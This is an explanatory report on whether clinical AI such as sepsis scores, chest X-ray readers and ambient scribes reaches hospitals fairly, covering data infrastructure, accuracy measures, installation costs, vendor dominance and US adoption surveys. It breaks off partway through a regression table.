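# Equity of clinical AI when only well-resourced hospitals can deploy it

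## Clinical AI and the hospital systems it depends on

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that estimates a patient's risk, reads scans or drafts medical notes, using patterns from large collections of past data. Nearly all of it relies on data that a hospital already holds in digital form, mainly from digital radiology and the electronic health record (EHR), the software staff use to store patient data and order tests and treatment. A hospital that keeps its charts on paper has little data that such a tool can use. Clinical AI therefore tends to arrive first in well-resourced hospitals, those with the money, staff and digital systems to buy, run and check it.

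Clinical AI reaches well-resourced hospitals first, which raises a question of equity. Equity here means both fair access to its benefits and fair exposure to its errors. Exposure to errors matters because a poor tool harms patients through missed disease and needless treatment. Putting the same software in every hospital would not by itself make care fair.

### Three tools and the data they need

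Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run a sepsis risk score in the background. These scores are predictive AI, which ASTP/ONC, the US federal office for health information technology, defines as statistical or machine-learning models that classify individuals or give them a risk score. A prominent example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems supplies with its electronic health record (EHR). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's own count, 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and shows an alert when the score passes the hospital's chosen cut-off. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model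 Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists its inputs as age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments, medicines, procedures and past use of care. These data have to be in the EHR on time. If a nurse writes down a blood pressure at two o'clock but doesn't enter it until six, the scores calculated in between can't use it.

An AI chest X-ray reader needs a digital image and a network connection. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such product, Qure.ai's qXR, works in English hospitals. The hospital replaces the patient's identity with a code and sends the image to the company's cloud servers, where the software checks it for 29 types of abnormality and returns a marked-up copy to the hospital's image store. *Artificial intelligence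 as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* describes a similar product in the emergency department of a hospital in Mardin, Türkiye. The software analyses each X-ray as it reaches the image store and draws a coloured box around the suspect area, with a confidence score from 1 to 100.

A hospital can have a tool without gaining much from it, as the English trial illustrates. On randomly chosen days, the software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the reporting queue. Reports came sooner on those days (a median of 34 hours against 47), but the median time to a follow-up CT scan was 53 days either way. The time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days against 46, a difference well within what chance could produce. Radiologists had the software's markings on all days, so the trial tested the effect of reordering the queue and could not test the software's reading of the X-rays.

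An ambient scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and uses generative AI to draft the note. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes the version at Stanford Health Care in California, Microsoft's DAX Copilot. The doctor records the visit through the EHR's phone app, and within minutes the software drafts the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan for the doctor to review. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, stresses that the draft is not a direct record of the visit, because the software converts sound to digital data, then to text, then to a note. Errors can enter at any of these steps. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a 16-week trial at an Australian hospital service in which clinicians accepted 58%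 of drafts unchanged on average, and the evaluators found some incorrect or invented content. A scribe depends less on a hospital's stored data than a sepsis score does, but it still needs clear sound, a network and an EHR to put the note in.

### Records, scans and interoperability

In digital radiology, the scanner produces a computer file instead of film. A picture archiving and communication system (PACS) stores these files and displays them on screens. Most use a common file format, DICOM, so that equipment from different makers can share images. Lobi, Namugenyi and Adeniyi (2025) explain in *Knowledge, Utilisation, and Challenges of Medical Doctors* that a hospital can do without film and paper altogether if it connects its PACS to its electronic records and the radiology department's information system. Radiology went digital early, and AI developers followed. *Establishing a framework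 for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* reports that radiology accounts for nearly 80% of the more than 1,200 AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration had approved by April 2026.

Interoperability is the ability of separate health information systems to exchange data and to use what they receive. Using the data is often harder than exchanging it. If a laboratory sends its results as a scanned page, a doctor can read them, but a risk score that requires a number in a particular field cannot use them. Even in one hospital group with a single EHR, Dutta's team had to match each of the sepsis model's inputs to its local equivalent before the model could run.

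In a fully digital hospital, vital signs and laboratory results enter the EHR as numbers, an X-ray appears on screen soon after it is taken, and a new tool can use all of this data. In a hospital with paper charts and film, someone would have to type in or photograph the same information before any of the tools above could use it.

Many hospitals sit between the two. European and US hospitals have largely replaced film with PACS, while a significant share of public hospitals in low- and middle-income countries, including China, still hand over images mainly on film, according to *Development of a digital cloud imaging platform based on a “pay-for-performance” model*. In South Africa's Eastern Cape, the provincial health department installed PACS in most of its tertiary hospitals (the top referral level) in 2015, but a decade later its extension to district hospitals was still a proposal.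 Installed systems also vary in reliability and function. Lobi and colleagues surveyed doctors at one of the tertiary hospitals, in Mthatha, and 64% reported connectivity problems, with power failures among the causes (only 66 doctors answered, about a third of those asked). In Vietnam, *Status of Digital Health Technology Adoption in 5 Vietnamese Hospitals* found a PACS in all five hospitals, but in two of them outside vendors largely ran the system and it offered only a few functions.

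### Types of hospital

Studies of which hospitals have clinical AI group them under a few labels, most of them American. An academic hospital trains doctors and conducts research, usually with a medical school. A system-affiliated hospital belongs to a group of hospitals under common ownership or management, though the ASTP/ONC definition also includes some single hospitals that own or lease several other care organisations. An independent hospital belongs to no system. A rural hospital is outside any metropolitan statistical area, the federal unit for a city and its surroundings. A safety-net hospital treats many patients who have no insurance or who rely on Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, but the term has no single agreed definition.

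The labels overlap and are only rough guides to resources. Mass General Brigham, the Massachusetts group where Dutta's team works, runs two academic hospitals, five community hospitals and two critical access hospitals on the same EHR. MetroHealth, a large safety-net hospital in Cleveland, was one of the four sites where Wong and colleagues tested the new sepsis model.

"Critical access hospital" is a legal category, and summaries often get it wrong. AHA's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap*, a briefing from the American Hospital Association, describes such hospitals as small facilities at least 35 miles from the next hospital, and ASTP/ONC gives much the same definition. The actual rules, in eCFR's *Conditions of Participation* (the online federal code), are looser on distance and stricter on other points:

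- The hospital has no more than 25 inpatient beds, keeps acute patients for an average of no more than 96 hours over the year, and offers emergency care around the clock.
- It lies in a rural area, or in an area that the government treats as rural, which can include places inside a metropolitan area.
- It is more than a 35-mile drive on primary roads from any other hospital or critical access hospital. In mountains, or where there are only secondary roads, 15 miles is enough.
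- The distance rule does not apply if the state certified the hospital as a "necessary provider" before January 1, 2006.

The exemption covers many hospitals. The health department's inspector general mapped critical access hospitals for HHS OIG's *Most Critical Access Hospitals Would Not Meet the Location Requirements* (2013) and found that nearly two-thirds would have failed the location rules if they had needed to enrol again. That count is old, but the exemption still stands. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, restated it in August 2026 in *Critical Access Hospital (CAH) Evaluation of Compliance*, along with a plan to review every existing critical access hospital's location once a decade from 2033. Medicare pays hospitals with this status according to their costs, which generally means more financial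 support. Critical access hospitals are small by law, and many are also remote, but the status alone doesn't show that a hospital is remote.

### How to read accuracy figures

Accuracy studies of clinical AI report several measures, and a tool can do well on one and poorly on another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested version 2 of the Epic score in three Boston-area hospitals without local retraining, and counted any score of 25 or more as an alert. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of nearly 32,000 hospital visits.

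Out of every 1,000 visits, 33 involved sepsis. The tool's sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, was 62%, so it flagged about 20 of the 33 and missed 13. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool correctly does not flag. Even with a specificity of 87.6%, it would produce about 120 false alerts across the 967 visits without sepsis. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, was about 20 out of 140, or 14.5%, so staff would answer about six false alarms for each real case.

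Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. With $p$ for the share of patients who have it,

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

Dutta and colleagues found sepsis in 0.9% of visits at the two critical access hospitals in the Mass General Brigham group. If the same software kept its Boston sensitivity and specificity there, the lower prevalence alone would reduce its positive predictive value to about 4%, or some 22 false alarms for each real case.

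AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a cut-off. It is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Boston figure was 0.86. Because AUROC doesn't depend directly on how common the condition is, it can hide the problem described in the previous paragraph. In Dutta's study, AUROC was nearly the same at the academic hospitals (0.88) and the critical access hospitals (0.89), but a summary of positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity was 0.25 at the academic hospitals and 0.12 at the critical access ones. The critical access figure is based on only 102 sepsis cases, but the difference is in the direction one would expect from the arithmetic.

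Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should fall ill. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. If it doubled every patient's true risk, its AUROC would stay the same but every prediction would be wrong. The Epic score is not a probability, and busy staff could easily miss that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

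Published figures also depend on researchers' choices. Tuttle's team got its 0.86 by using only the highest score from each hospital visit. When they judged the model's predictions hour by hour through the stay, which is closer to what a doctor on the ward experiences, AUROC dropped to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Dutta's team found that the definition of sepsis matters too, measuring AUROCs from 0.85 to 0.94 for the same model and the same patients across three standard definitions. Figures from different hospitals can be safely compared only when they were calculated in the same way.

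### Three routes to inequity

A hospital can have no tool, a tool that fits its patients badly, or a tool that it cannot check. These problems are worth distinguishing because fixing one can cause another. For example, a free sepsis score would give a small hospital a tool, but if nobody there could test it, the quality of its alerts would be unknown.

Patients at hospitals without a clinical AI tool miss any benefit it brings, but they also avoid its mistakes. This gap is the most visible because surveys can measure it. In 2024, half of US critical access hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 80% of other hospitals. How much those patients lose depends on how much the tool helps. A hospital without the X-ray prioritization used in the English trial would have lost very little.

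A poorly fitting tool is harder to notice than a missing one, because the hospital still counts as having AI. The usual cause is dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For AI scribes, the difference may be in speech, and *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* lists as an open question how well they transcribe patients and clinicians with differing accents. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes a scribe that Singapore General Hospital, which has more than 1,700 beds, built to handle its mix of English, Mandarin, Malay, Tamil and Cantonese. A small hospital mostly has to take what vendors sell. Retraining a model on local patients is another option, but it requires a lot of data. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 patient visits to retrain the sepsis score. Its two critical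 access hospitals together recorded some 11,000 visits in five and a half months, so either one alone would need around twenty years to collect as many.

In the third case, the hospital has a tool that may work well, but nobody on site can check. Wong and colleagues calculated the cut-off at which the sepsis score would catch 60% of cases in each of their four health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though both had already tuned the model to their own patients. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed more sepsis cases than it intended, and no error message would have appeared. To find the right cut-off, a hospital needs people who can pull its own records and compare alerts with what happened to the patients. ASTP/ONC found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely than others to report this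 kind of local evaluation.

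## What a hospital needs to install and run an AI tool

Before a hospital chooses a cut-off for a sepsis score, it has to get its own data to the model and the model's result to someone who can act on it. Both require equipment, software and staff that usually don't come with the tool.

### From a bedside reading to an alert

A sepsis model calculates its score from routine measurements and blood tests. A nurse takes the patient's temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure, then types them into the EHR or confirms readings that a bedside monitor has sent there. The laboratory's analyser passes each blood test result to the laboratory's computer system, which sends it to the EHR as an electronic message. If the laboratory system isn't connected to the EHR, the model runs without the result.

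Next, the hospital matches its data to the model's inputs. One hospital's EHR may list a test as "lactate" and another's as "lactic acid, venous", so many hospitals attach a standard code to each test, often from LOINC, an international catalogue of codes for laboratory tests and clinical measurements. Units have to match as well. A lactate of 2 millimoles per litre, near the top of the normal range, is the same as 18 milligrams per decilitre. A model built to take millimoles per litre will treat an input of 18 as a sign of severe shock.

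Mistakes at this step can be hard to see. If the laboratory changes a test's code and nobody updates the match, the result stops reaching the model. Most risk scores can run with some values missing, because few patients have every test. Staff may therefore keep seeing a plausible score that leaves the result out.

The software then calculates the score, on the hospital's own servers or the vendor's, and sends it back to the EHR, which shows an alert if the score passes the cut-off. The alert helps the patient only if a nurse or doctor sees it, examines the patient and starts treatment. A small hospital may have no doctor on the ward at night to do this.

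Son Llàtzer, a 450-bed hospital in Palma, Spain, had most of this chain in place long before it installed an AI model for sepsis. *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* (Giglio, Macias-Fassio and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hospital's trained clinicians had assessed every suspected sepsis case under a formal protocol since 2006, and that a simpler, rule-based program had flagged at-risk patients since 2011. When the hospital added the new model, BIAlert-Sepsis, to its EHR in March 2019, it needed only a month to adapt the system and train staff. A hospital without that history would have to set up a way to respond to the alerts as well as install the software.

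### From a scan to a marked-up image

An imaging tool needs less data from the ward, but the hospital must be able to send scans to the model and receive the results. A digital detector records the X-ray and produces a DICOM file, which holds the image and a header with details such as the patient's identity, the body part and the type of scan. The file goes to the PACS, the hospital's image archive, where a forwarding rule checks the header and copies suitable scans to the model. The model may run on a hospital server or in the cloud, and its result returns to the PACS, usually as an extra image with marks on it. Some tools also send a priority level to the radiology worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a report.

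Any of these steps can fail while the others work. If the header names the wrong body part, the rule skips the scan. If the result can't return to the PACS, doctors have to open a second program to see it. If the priority level doesn't reach the worklist, an urgent scan stays in its usual place in the queue.

*Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes how five National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in England and Wales tried to install HealthVCF, a tool that looks for spinal fractures on routine CT scans. They had help that most hospitals would not get. A research grant covered the lead clinicians' time, and a team in Oxford, where the tool had been in use since 2018, shared its paperwork. Even so, data-protection approval took between 5 and 13 months, and the four hospitals that went live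 needed another 7 to 13 months to analyse their first scan. The fifth spent a year settling how the project's research and clinical sides fitted together, then withdrew after its data-protection team raised new questions about indemnity and procurement.

The forwarding rule caused trouble at two of the hospitals. At one, the PACS lead could not at first create the rule, so staff transferred scans by hand once a week, and a scan could wait days for analysis. At the other, the rule sent more than 100 copies of the same scan, which triggered many repeat alerts on the workstation. The hospital, its radiology contractor and the vendor worked on the problem for twelve weeks without finding the cause. The vendor eventually wrote a patch that let through only one scan per patient per day, which stopped the duplicates but would also block a second scan taken later that day.

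Control of the PACS greatly affected the cost and speed of installation. At one hospital, the PACS lead set up the server and the forwarding rule in advance, at no extra cost. At two others, an outside company ran the radiology service, and the hospitals had to pay the company and wait for it. One of these was a large teaching hospital and the other a district general hospital, so large hospitals could have this problem too. In-house teams could also be slow. Two large teaching hospitals waited four and six months for their own IT departments to answer the first request.

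A tool can also pass every technical test and still reach staff too late. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* (Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues, 2026) studied a fracture detector in two Danish emergency departments, in Kolding and Vejle. The software, RB Fracture, adds a copy of the X-ray to the hospital's image archive (PACS) with a red box around any suspected fracture. Doctors, nurses and students in these departments read the X-rays first. In the evenings and at weekends, the only radiologist on duty reports just the urgent cases, so a quick second opinion ought to be useful.

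The AI tool's result took 8 minutes on average to appear, and sometimes 23. If a doctor already had the X-ray open, the PACS did not refresh it, and the doctor had to close and reopen the image to see the red box. By then the doctor might have made the decision or asked a senior colleague. Of the 56 staff who answered a survey, 51 were satisfied with the tool's ease of use, but 21 gave the delay as a reason for not using it, and only 24 agreed that it saved them time. The next-day review of X-rays led to treatment changes about as often after the tool arrived as before. That comparison used one month from each of three years, and it can't show whether the delay explains the lack of change. The manufacturer and the hospital traced the refresh fault to the PACS but never found its cause.

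### England's AI Diagnostic Fund

These studies cover a handful of hospitals. In 2023 NHS England, the body that runs England's health service, set out to install similar tools on a much larger scale. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) reports that NHS England's AI Diagnostic Fund gave £21 million to 12 imaging networks, regional groups that coordinate scanning services. The networks included 66 of England's 124 acute trusts (a trust is an NHS organisation that runs one or more hospitals). Most networks chose software for chest X-rays. The aims were to shorten queues, speed up lung cancer diagnosis and ease the pressure on staff.

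NHS England expected signed contracts by November 2023 and working tools from December. The first trusts went live in the spring of 2024. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using their tools. By June 2025, a year and a half after the planned start, the number had risen to 43, but about a third of the trusts still had no working tool, although the money had been available throughout.

The evaluators interviewed 51 people, watched 57 meetings and training sessions and read 166 documents. Ten of the 12 networks took part. The other two felt unable to spare the time; one had joined late and the other was struggling badly with its installation. The evaluation may therefore understate how hard the work was.

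Choosing a supplier took the first few months. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), the full report on this phase, describes panels of radiologists, radiographers, IT staff and managers who scored bids mainly on quality and price. Networks received between four and nine bids each, and some panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Two of the 16 suppliers won all the contracts that the evaluators could see. Several losing suppliers challenged the results, some by legal means. Equality was among the criteria, but it rarely affected the choice, and some of those involved saw it as box-ticking.

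A network could choose a tool but had no power to sign a contract for its trusts. In some networks one trust signed for the rest, while in others each trust arranged its own contract, which added several weeks.

Most of the remaining work then had to be done separately for each trust. Trusts had bought their PACS and radiology information systems (the software that manages bookings, worklists and reports) from different companies, so a connection that worked in one trust often did not work in the next. Each trust also had its own patient safety and data protection committees, with their own forms, and many would not or could not accept documents in another trust's format. Some committees met rarely, but one trust avoided a wait by having its clinical safety officer review the risks during a project meeting.

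Technical staff tested each connection on old scans. Some trusts then ran the tool in "shadow mode", where it analysed new scans but nobody used the results. Suppliers trained a few "super users", who were to train their colleagues. Staff had to finish their own reading of a scan before they looked at the software's. One trust's imaging system could not control access for individual users, so the trust kept a log of who had completed the training. The evaluators noted that such a log would be much harder to manage in an emergency department, where more staff use the system and staff change more often.

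One network avoided much of the repetition because all its trusts already shared a single PACS. It could develop the integration once and use the same priority labels (critical, high and standard) on every trust's worklist. A radiologist who led the network quoted a colleague as saying that these projects are usually "like skateboarding on gravel", but that in this network it was like skateboarding on concrete. A second network used the programme as an opportunity to move its trusts to a common PACS, which delayed this tool but should make later ones easier to install. The evidence favours a shared PACS but is thin, because it comes from one network and the evaluators did not measure how much time was saved.

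People also repeatedly mentioned the advantage of having a dedicated project manager, who arranged meetings, tracked deadlines and knew whose approval to seek. Few trusts had one. Elsewhere, radiographers, radiology managers and PACS administrators did the job on top of their own, and a radiographer at one such trust told the evaluators, "we're making it up as we're going along". A network manager described a trust with its own project manager as "flying ahead" of the others. These are impressions from people involved in the work, but the second phase of the evaluation found the same problem. In Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three of the evaluators, Kevin Herbert says that putting non-specialists in charge delayed the start at some sites.

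NHS England also required each trust to supply figures on its service before the tool went live, so that it could later measure the tool's effect. Seven networks had difficulty producing these figures quickly, often because staff had to link data from separate systems by hand. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, another of the evaluators, was surprised that many trusts were so poorly equipped to monitor the tools, and that this seemed to have played no part in funding decisions. The programme gave some trusts access to a tool they had lacked, but they could not tell how well it worked.

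### How the record vendor can ease or restrict outside tools

An AI tool that works through the EHR, such as a sepsis score or a scribe, has to take data out of the EHR and put its output back. If the tool comes from another company, the EHR vendor largely determines how it can do so.

Common standards make it easier to connect AI tools to electronic health records (EHRs). *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* describes two that work together: FHIR, a standard format for health data, and SMART, a method for connecting outside applications to commercial EHRs. But a tool that can access the data may still be restricted in where it appears and what it does. In a 2026 Viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA, Kannarkat, Abraham and King use the term "workflow blocking" for constraints on how interoperable tools function in practice. For example, an outside sepsis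 score might be able to read every blood test but not show its alert on the screen where nurses work. Nurses would have to open a separate window to find the alert, and few would do so on a busy ward.

In the United States, the electronic health record (EHR) vendor is often Epic. *A problem of Epic proportion* (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026) puts its 2024 share at 42.3% of acute care hospitals and 54.9% of their beds, and Fierce Healthcare's *The AI boom could boost Epic's position, health system execs say* gives a newer figure of 43.7% of the acute-care market. Epic's own AI tools are already connected to its EHR. In *Damn it, they’re good*, Wachter draws on a 2026 JAMA article he wrote with Julia Adler-Milstein and Sara Murray to explain that hospitals find built-in tools hard to resist because they can switch them on without a new integration project, already know the supplier,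 and can be confident that it will still exist in five years. An administrator at a large health system told Wachter that the system would take a B-grade tool from Epic over an A-minus tool from another company. Wachter also cites a 2025 study in which 79% of hospitals adopting AI chose tools from their EHR vendor.

Epic's pricing and product announcements strengthen this preference. It sells some AI tools in bundles at a single price, which undercuts many start-ups, and it typically announces new tools 6 to 12 months before they are ready, so customers hold off buying from anyone else. An outside supplier's position can also change quickly. Epic at first worked with Abridge and Microsoft on AI scribes, then built its own. Axios' *Health tech startups grapple with EHRs' embrace of AI* (2026) reports that Epic released its scribe in February 2026 as a built-in feature. Wachter discloses that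 he advises three companies that may compete with Epic, but he also uses Epic at work and credits the company with a strong product.

Abulibdeh and colleagues go further and call Epic's position a monopoly. They argue that its software locks customers in, because they need Epic-certified staff to set it up and connect other products, and because data moves more smoothly between Epic hospitals than between Epic hospitals and others. They cite a finding that data exchange is over five times more likely between hospitals with the same vendor than between those with different ones. Leaving Epic also costs a large health system hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Two competitors, Particle Health and CureIS, have sued Epic. Particle alleges that Epic obstructed its access to patient data, and CureIS alleges that Epic pressured customers to replace its products. Epic denies both sets of claims,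 and the courts had not ruled on either when the article came out in March 2026.

Epic's defenders reasonably reply, according to the same article, that hospitals choose Epic after long comparisons with its rivals, and that a single platform spares them many of the integration problems that the English trusts ran into. This argument is especially strong for a small hospital, which may have nobody who can match data codes or maintain a connection, so a built-in tool may be the only kind it can run. But its choice of AI then depends on its choice of EHR, which it may have made years earlier for other reasons. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* found that hospitals with Epic were far more likely than others to adopt generative AI early.

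Well-resourced hospitals can also build their own tools. Michael Hasselberg of Nebraska Medicine told Axios that this has never been easier for a health system with its own data scientists and engineers. For small and medium-sized organisations, *The Elastic Electronic Health Record* proposes ready-made modules from other suppliers as a cheaper option, but vendors would have to open up their configuration tools through standard interfaces. In early 2026 Epic announced Agent Factory, a platform on which customers can build and monitor AI agents. Wachter thought it was unclear whether the platform would make outside products easier to connect.

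### What installation and upkeep cost

Few hospitals publish what they pay for AI. The figures below come from different countries and cover different things, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| What the money covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis score: installation and connection to hospital systems | €200,000, once | Giglio and colleagues |
| Sepsis score: monitoring, support and retraining | €100,000 a year | Giglio and colleagues |
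| Spinal-fracture tool: server space and set-up | £6,110 (estimate) | Vijjhalwar and colleagues |
| Spinal-fracture tool: IT support from an outside contractor | £15,000 at one hospital, £20,000 at another | Vijjhalwar and colleagues |
| Chest-imaging tools: national grant | £21 million, or about £318,000 per trust on average | Ramsay and colleagues |

The English average is a grant divided by the number of trusts, not a price. Suppliers treat their prices as commercially sensitive, so the full report on the fund lists types of cost without amounts. It found that suppliers charged for set-up and then for each scan, based on the number of scans in earlier years. It found no separate funding for extra staff time, training, safety paperwork or IT equipment. Trusts had to cover these from existing budgets, which is easier for a trust that already has spare staff and modern equipment.

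For the second phase, Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, planned to collect product fees, deployment and training costs, and licence lengths from up to 12 trusts. Herbert describes the resulting implementation costs as "quite modest" for a radiology department, but warns of notable gaps in the figures because trusts had to reconstruct their spending afterwards. Total costs were slightly lower than in the period just before the tools arrived, but the gain in patients' health was negligible. Some trusts also pulled clinicians away from their regular work to manage the project, so a modest bill can hide a loss of service.

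Delays and supplier failures add to the cost. One network lead worried that a two-year contract would expire before the tool was running. At another site, the supplier went bankrupt and the trust had to stop using the software.

Whether a tool pays for itself depends partly on who keeps the savings. *Why AI is good for our health but may hurt our wallets (2024)* points out that under existing payment methods, AI usually adds a cost to a hospital's budget. By contrast, Giglio and colleagues estimate that the Spanish sepsis score saved about €1,800 per sepsis patient through shorter stays and fewer admissions to intensive care, for a return of 528% over five years. But they compared the hospital only with its own past, so other changes in care may explain some of the difference. They also priced each day saved at the full average tariff, which they acknowledge gives an upper limit because a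 hospital still has to pay its staff and usually fills the empty bed.

Even if the result is accurate, it may not hold at a smaller hospital. The Spanish system costs €700,000 over five years, or €140,000 a year. Son Llàtzer treated roughly 750 sepsis patients a year before adopting the model, so the cost is about €190 per patient. At the same price, a hospital with 75 such patients a year would pay almost €1,900 per patient, more than the estimated saving. A vendor might charge a small hospital less, but the work of connecting the model to the EHR does not shrink in proportion to the number of beds.

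## Which hospitals use AI and which do not

The cost of connecting an AI tool burdens small hospitals most, and surveys in the United States show which hospitals have the tools. Nearly all the national figures come from one questionnaire, the information technology supplement to the American Hospital Association's annual survey. The association sends it to chief executives and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's computer systems fill it in. Between 51% and 58% of hospitals replied each year from 2023 to 2025. Most researchers give extra weight to replies from the types of hospital that answer least often.

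### The infrastructure gap

Almost every American hospital now has an EHR, so hospitals differ mainly in what their EHR can do. *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records* (Anzalone, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed rural and urban hospitals from 2008 to 2023. A 2009 federal law created payments for hospitals that adopted certified EHRs, and the share of hospitals with a comprehensive EHR, which includes doctors' notes, test ordering and decision support, rose from 2% in 2008 to 75% in 2020. The gap between rural and urban hospitals peaked at 25 percentage points in 2016. In 2021–2023, rural hospitals were still 4 to 15 points behind in advanced functions, especially data exchange, reports to public health agencies and records of patients' social needs. The study had no consistent data on which hospitals belonged to a larger system, so part of this gap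 may be due to hospitals' independence rather than their location.

Hospitals in poor areas are behind as well. *Adoption of Health Information Technologies by Area Socioeconomic Deprivation Among US Hospitals* (Yan, Apathy and Chen, 2025) compared the most deprived quarter of hospital areas with the rest, using surveys from 2018 to 2023. In the most deprived areas, 79% of hospitals could search for a patient's records at other providers, compared with 91% elsewhere, and 50% had outside clinical data available electronically, compared with 70%. Hospital size, location, ownership and other measured factors explained about 60% of each gap. Without outside data, a risk score may be too low for a patient whose diagnoses and medicines are in another hospital's records.

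Hospitals that provide a lot of telehealth also tend to use AI, which needs much of the same groundwork. Liu (2026), in *Telehealth Scale and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Tiers Across Clinical and Operational Domains*, sorted 6,173 hospitals into three tiers by how much clinical AI they reported in 2024. The number of video visits was the strongest predictor of being in the top tier. But the bottom tier included both hospitals that reported no AI and those that left the AI questions blank, and 91% of that tier also gave no figure for video visits. Some of the association may therefore reflect which hospitals fill in questionnaires. The association persists among hospitals that gave a figure, with 61% of those in the bottom tier reporting no video visits, compared with 13% in the top tier.

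### Predictive and generative AI in 2024

The table combines ASTP/ONC's rates for predictive AI with rates for generative AI from *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. Both sets of rates come from the same 2024 survey and count only tools that work through the EHR.

| Type of hospital | Predictive AI, 2023 | Predictive AI, 2024 | Generative AI, 2024 |
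|---|---|---|---|
| System-affiliated | 81% | 86% | 39% |
| Independent | 31% | 37% | 16% |
| Urban | 77% | 81% | 36% |
| Rural | 48% | 56% | 25% |
| Not critical access | 74% | 80% | 35% |
| Critical access | 46% | 50% | 24% |
| Epic as EHR vendor | 87% | 90% | 49% |
| Other EHR vendor | 48% | 50% | 13% |
| 400 beds or more | 90% | 96% | 42% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 53% | 59% | 27% |

ASTP/ONC left out hospitals that answered "don't know", while the generative AI study counted them as non-users, which lowers its rates slightly. The 13% for other vendors is a weighted average of the study's figures for each of those vendors.

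The largest gap in predictive AI use, 49 percentage points, was between hospitals that belong to a system and those that don't. Independent hospitals were also less likely to use or plan to use generative AI. In 2024, 69% were neither using it nor planning to within a year, compared with 32% of system-affiliated hospitals. Only 6.5% of for-profit hospitals used generative AI, but 51% planned to within a year. Many belong to chains, which can introduce a tool at all their hospitals at once, so their use can rise quickly.

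Smaller hospitals that have AI depend more on their EHR vendor. Among critical access hospitals with predictive AI, 90% had models from the vendor and 36% had models from a third party. Among other hospitals with predictive AI, 77% had vendor models and 56% had third-party models. Only 23% of independent hospitals with predictive AI had built any models themselves, compared with 55% of system-affiliated ones.

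### The 2025 survey

In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed replies from 2,203 hospitals to the 2025 survey. Of these hospitals, 69% used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI, whether or not it worked through the EHR. (One sentence of the paper gives 66% for predictive AI, but that is the share using both kinds; its tables and conclusion give 69%.) A fifth used neither. The most common uses were drafting notes from recorded consultations (73%), predicting inpatients' risks (70%) and identifying high-risk outpatients who need follow-up (59%). AI helped interpret medical images at 55% of hospitals. Hospitals that reported any of the 16 listed uses reported about nine on average.

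ASTP/ONC's figure for hospital use of predictive AI in the EHR was 71% in 2024, and the nearest figure in the 2025 survey is 57%. The drop is probably due to a change in the question, not to hospitals switching off their models. The 2024 question covered models that show their output in the EHR or in an app embedded in it or launched from it. The 2025 survey asked separately about AI integrated into the EHR and AI that isn't, and an app launched from the EHR could fall under either. The treatment of "don't know" answers also changed, but this explains little of the drop, because counting those hospitals as non-users would only lower the 2024 figure to about 68.5%.

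The share of hospitals using generative AI within the EHR rose from 32% in 2024 to 61%, slightly above the 56% that would have resulted if every hospital planning to adopt it in the next year had done so. Richwine and colleagues describe use as more than double the 2024 rate, but this overstates the growth because their 77% includes tools outside the EHR and the 2024 figure does not.

### What explains the differences

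Raw rates can mislead because disadvantages overlap. The median rural hospital in Anzalone and colleagues' data had 43 beds, compared with about 228 for the median urban one, so comparing rural and urban hospitals partly means comparing small and large ones. Richwine and colleagues used regression to separate such factors. Each figure below is the estimated percentage-point difference in the chance of using AI between hospitals that differ in one characteristic but are alike in the others.

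| Characteristic, and the comparison group | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| System-affiliated (independent) | +24.4 | +16.3 |
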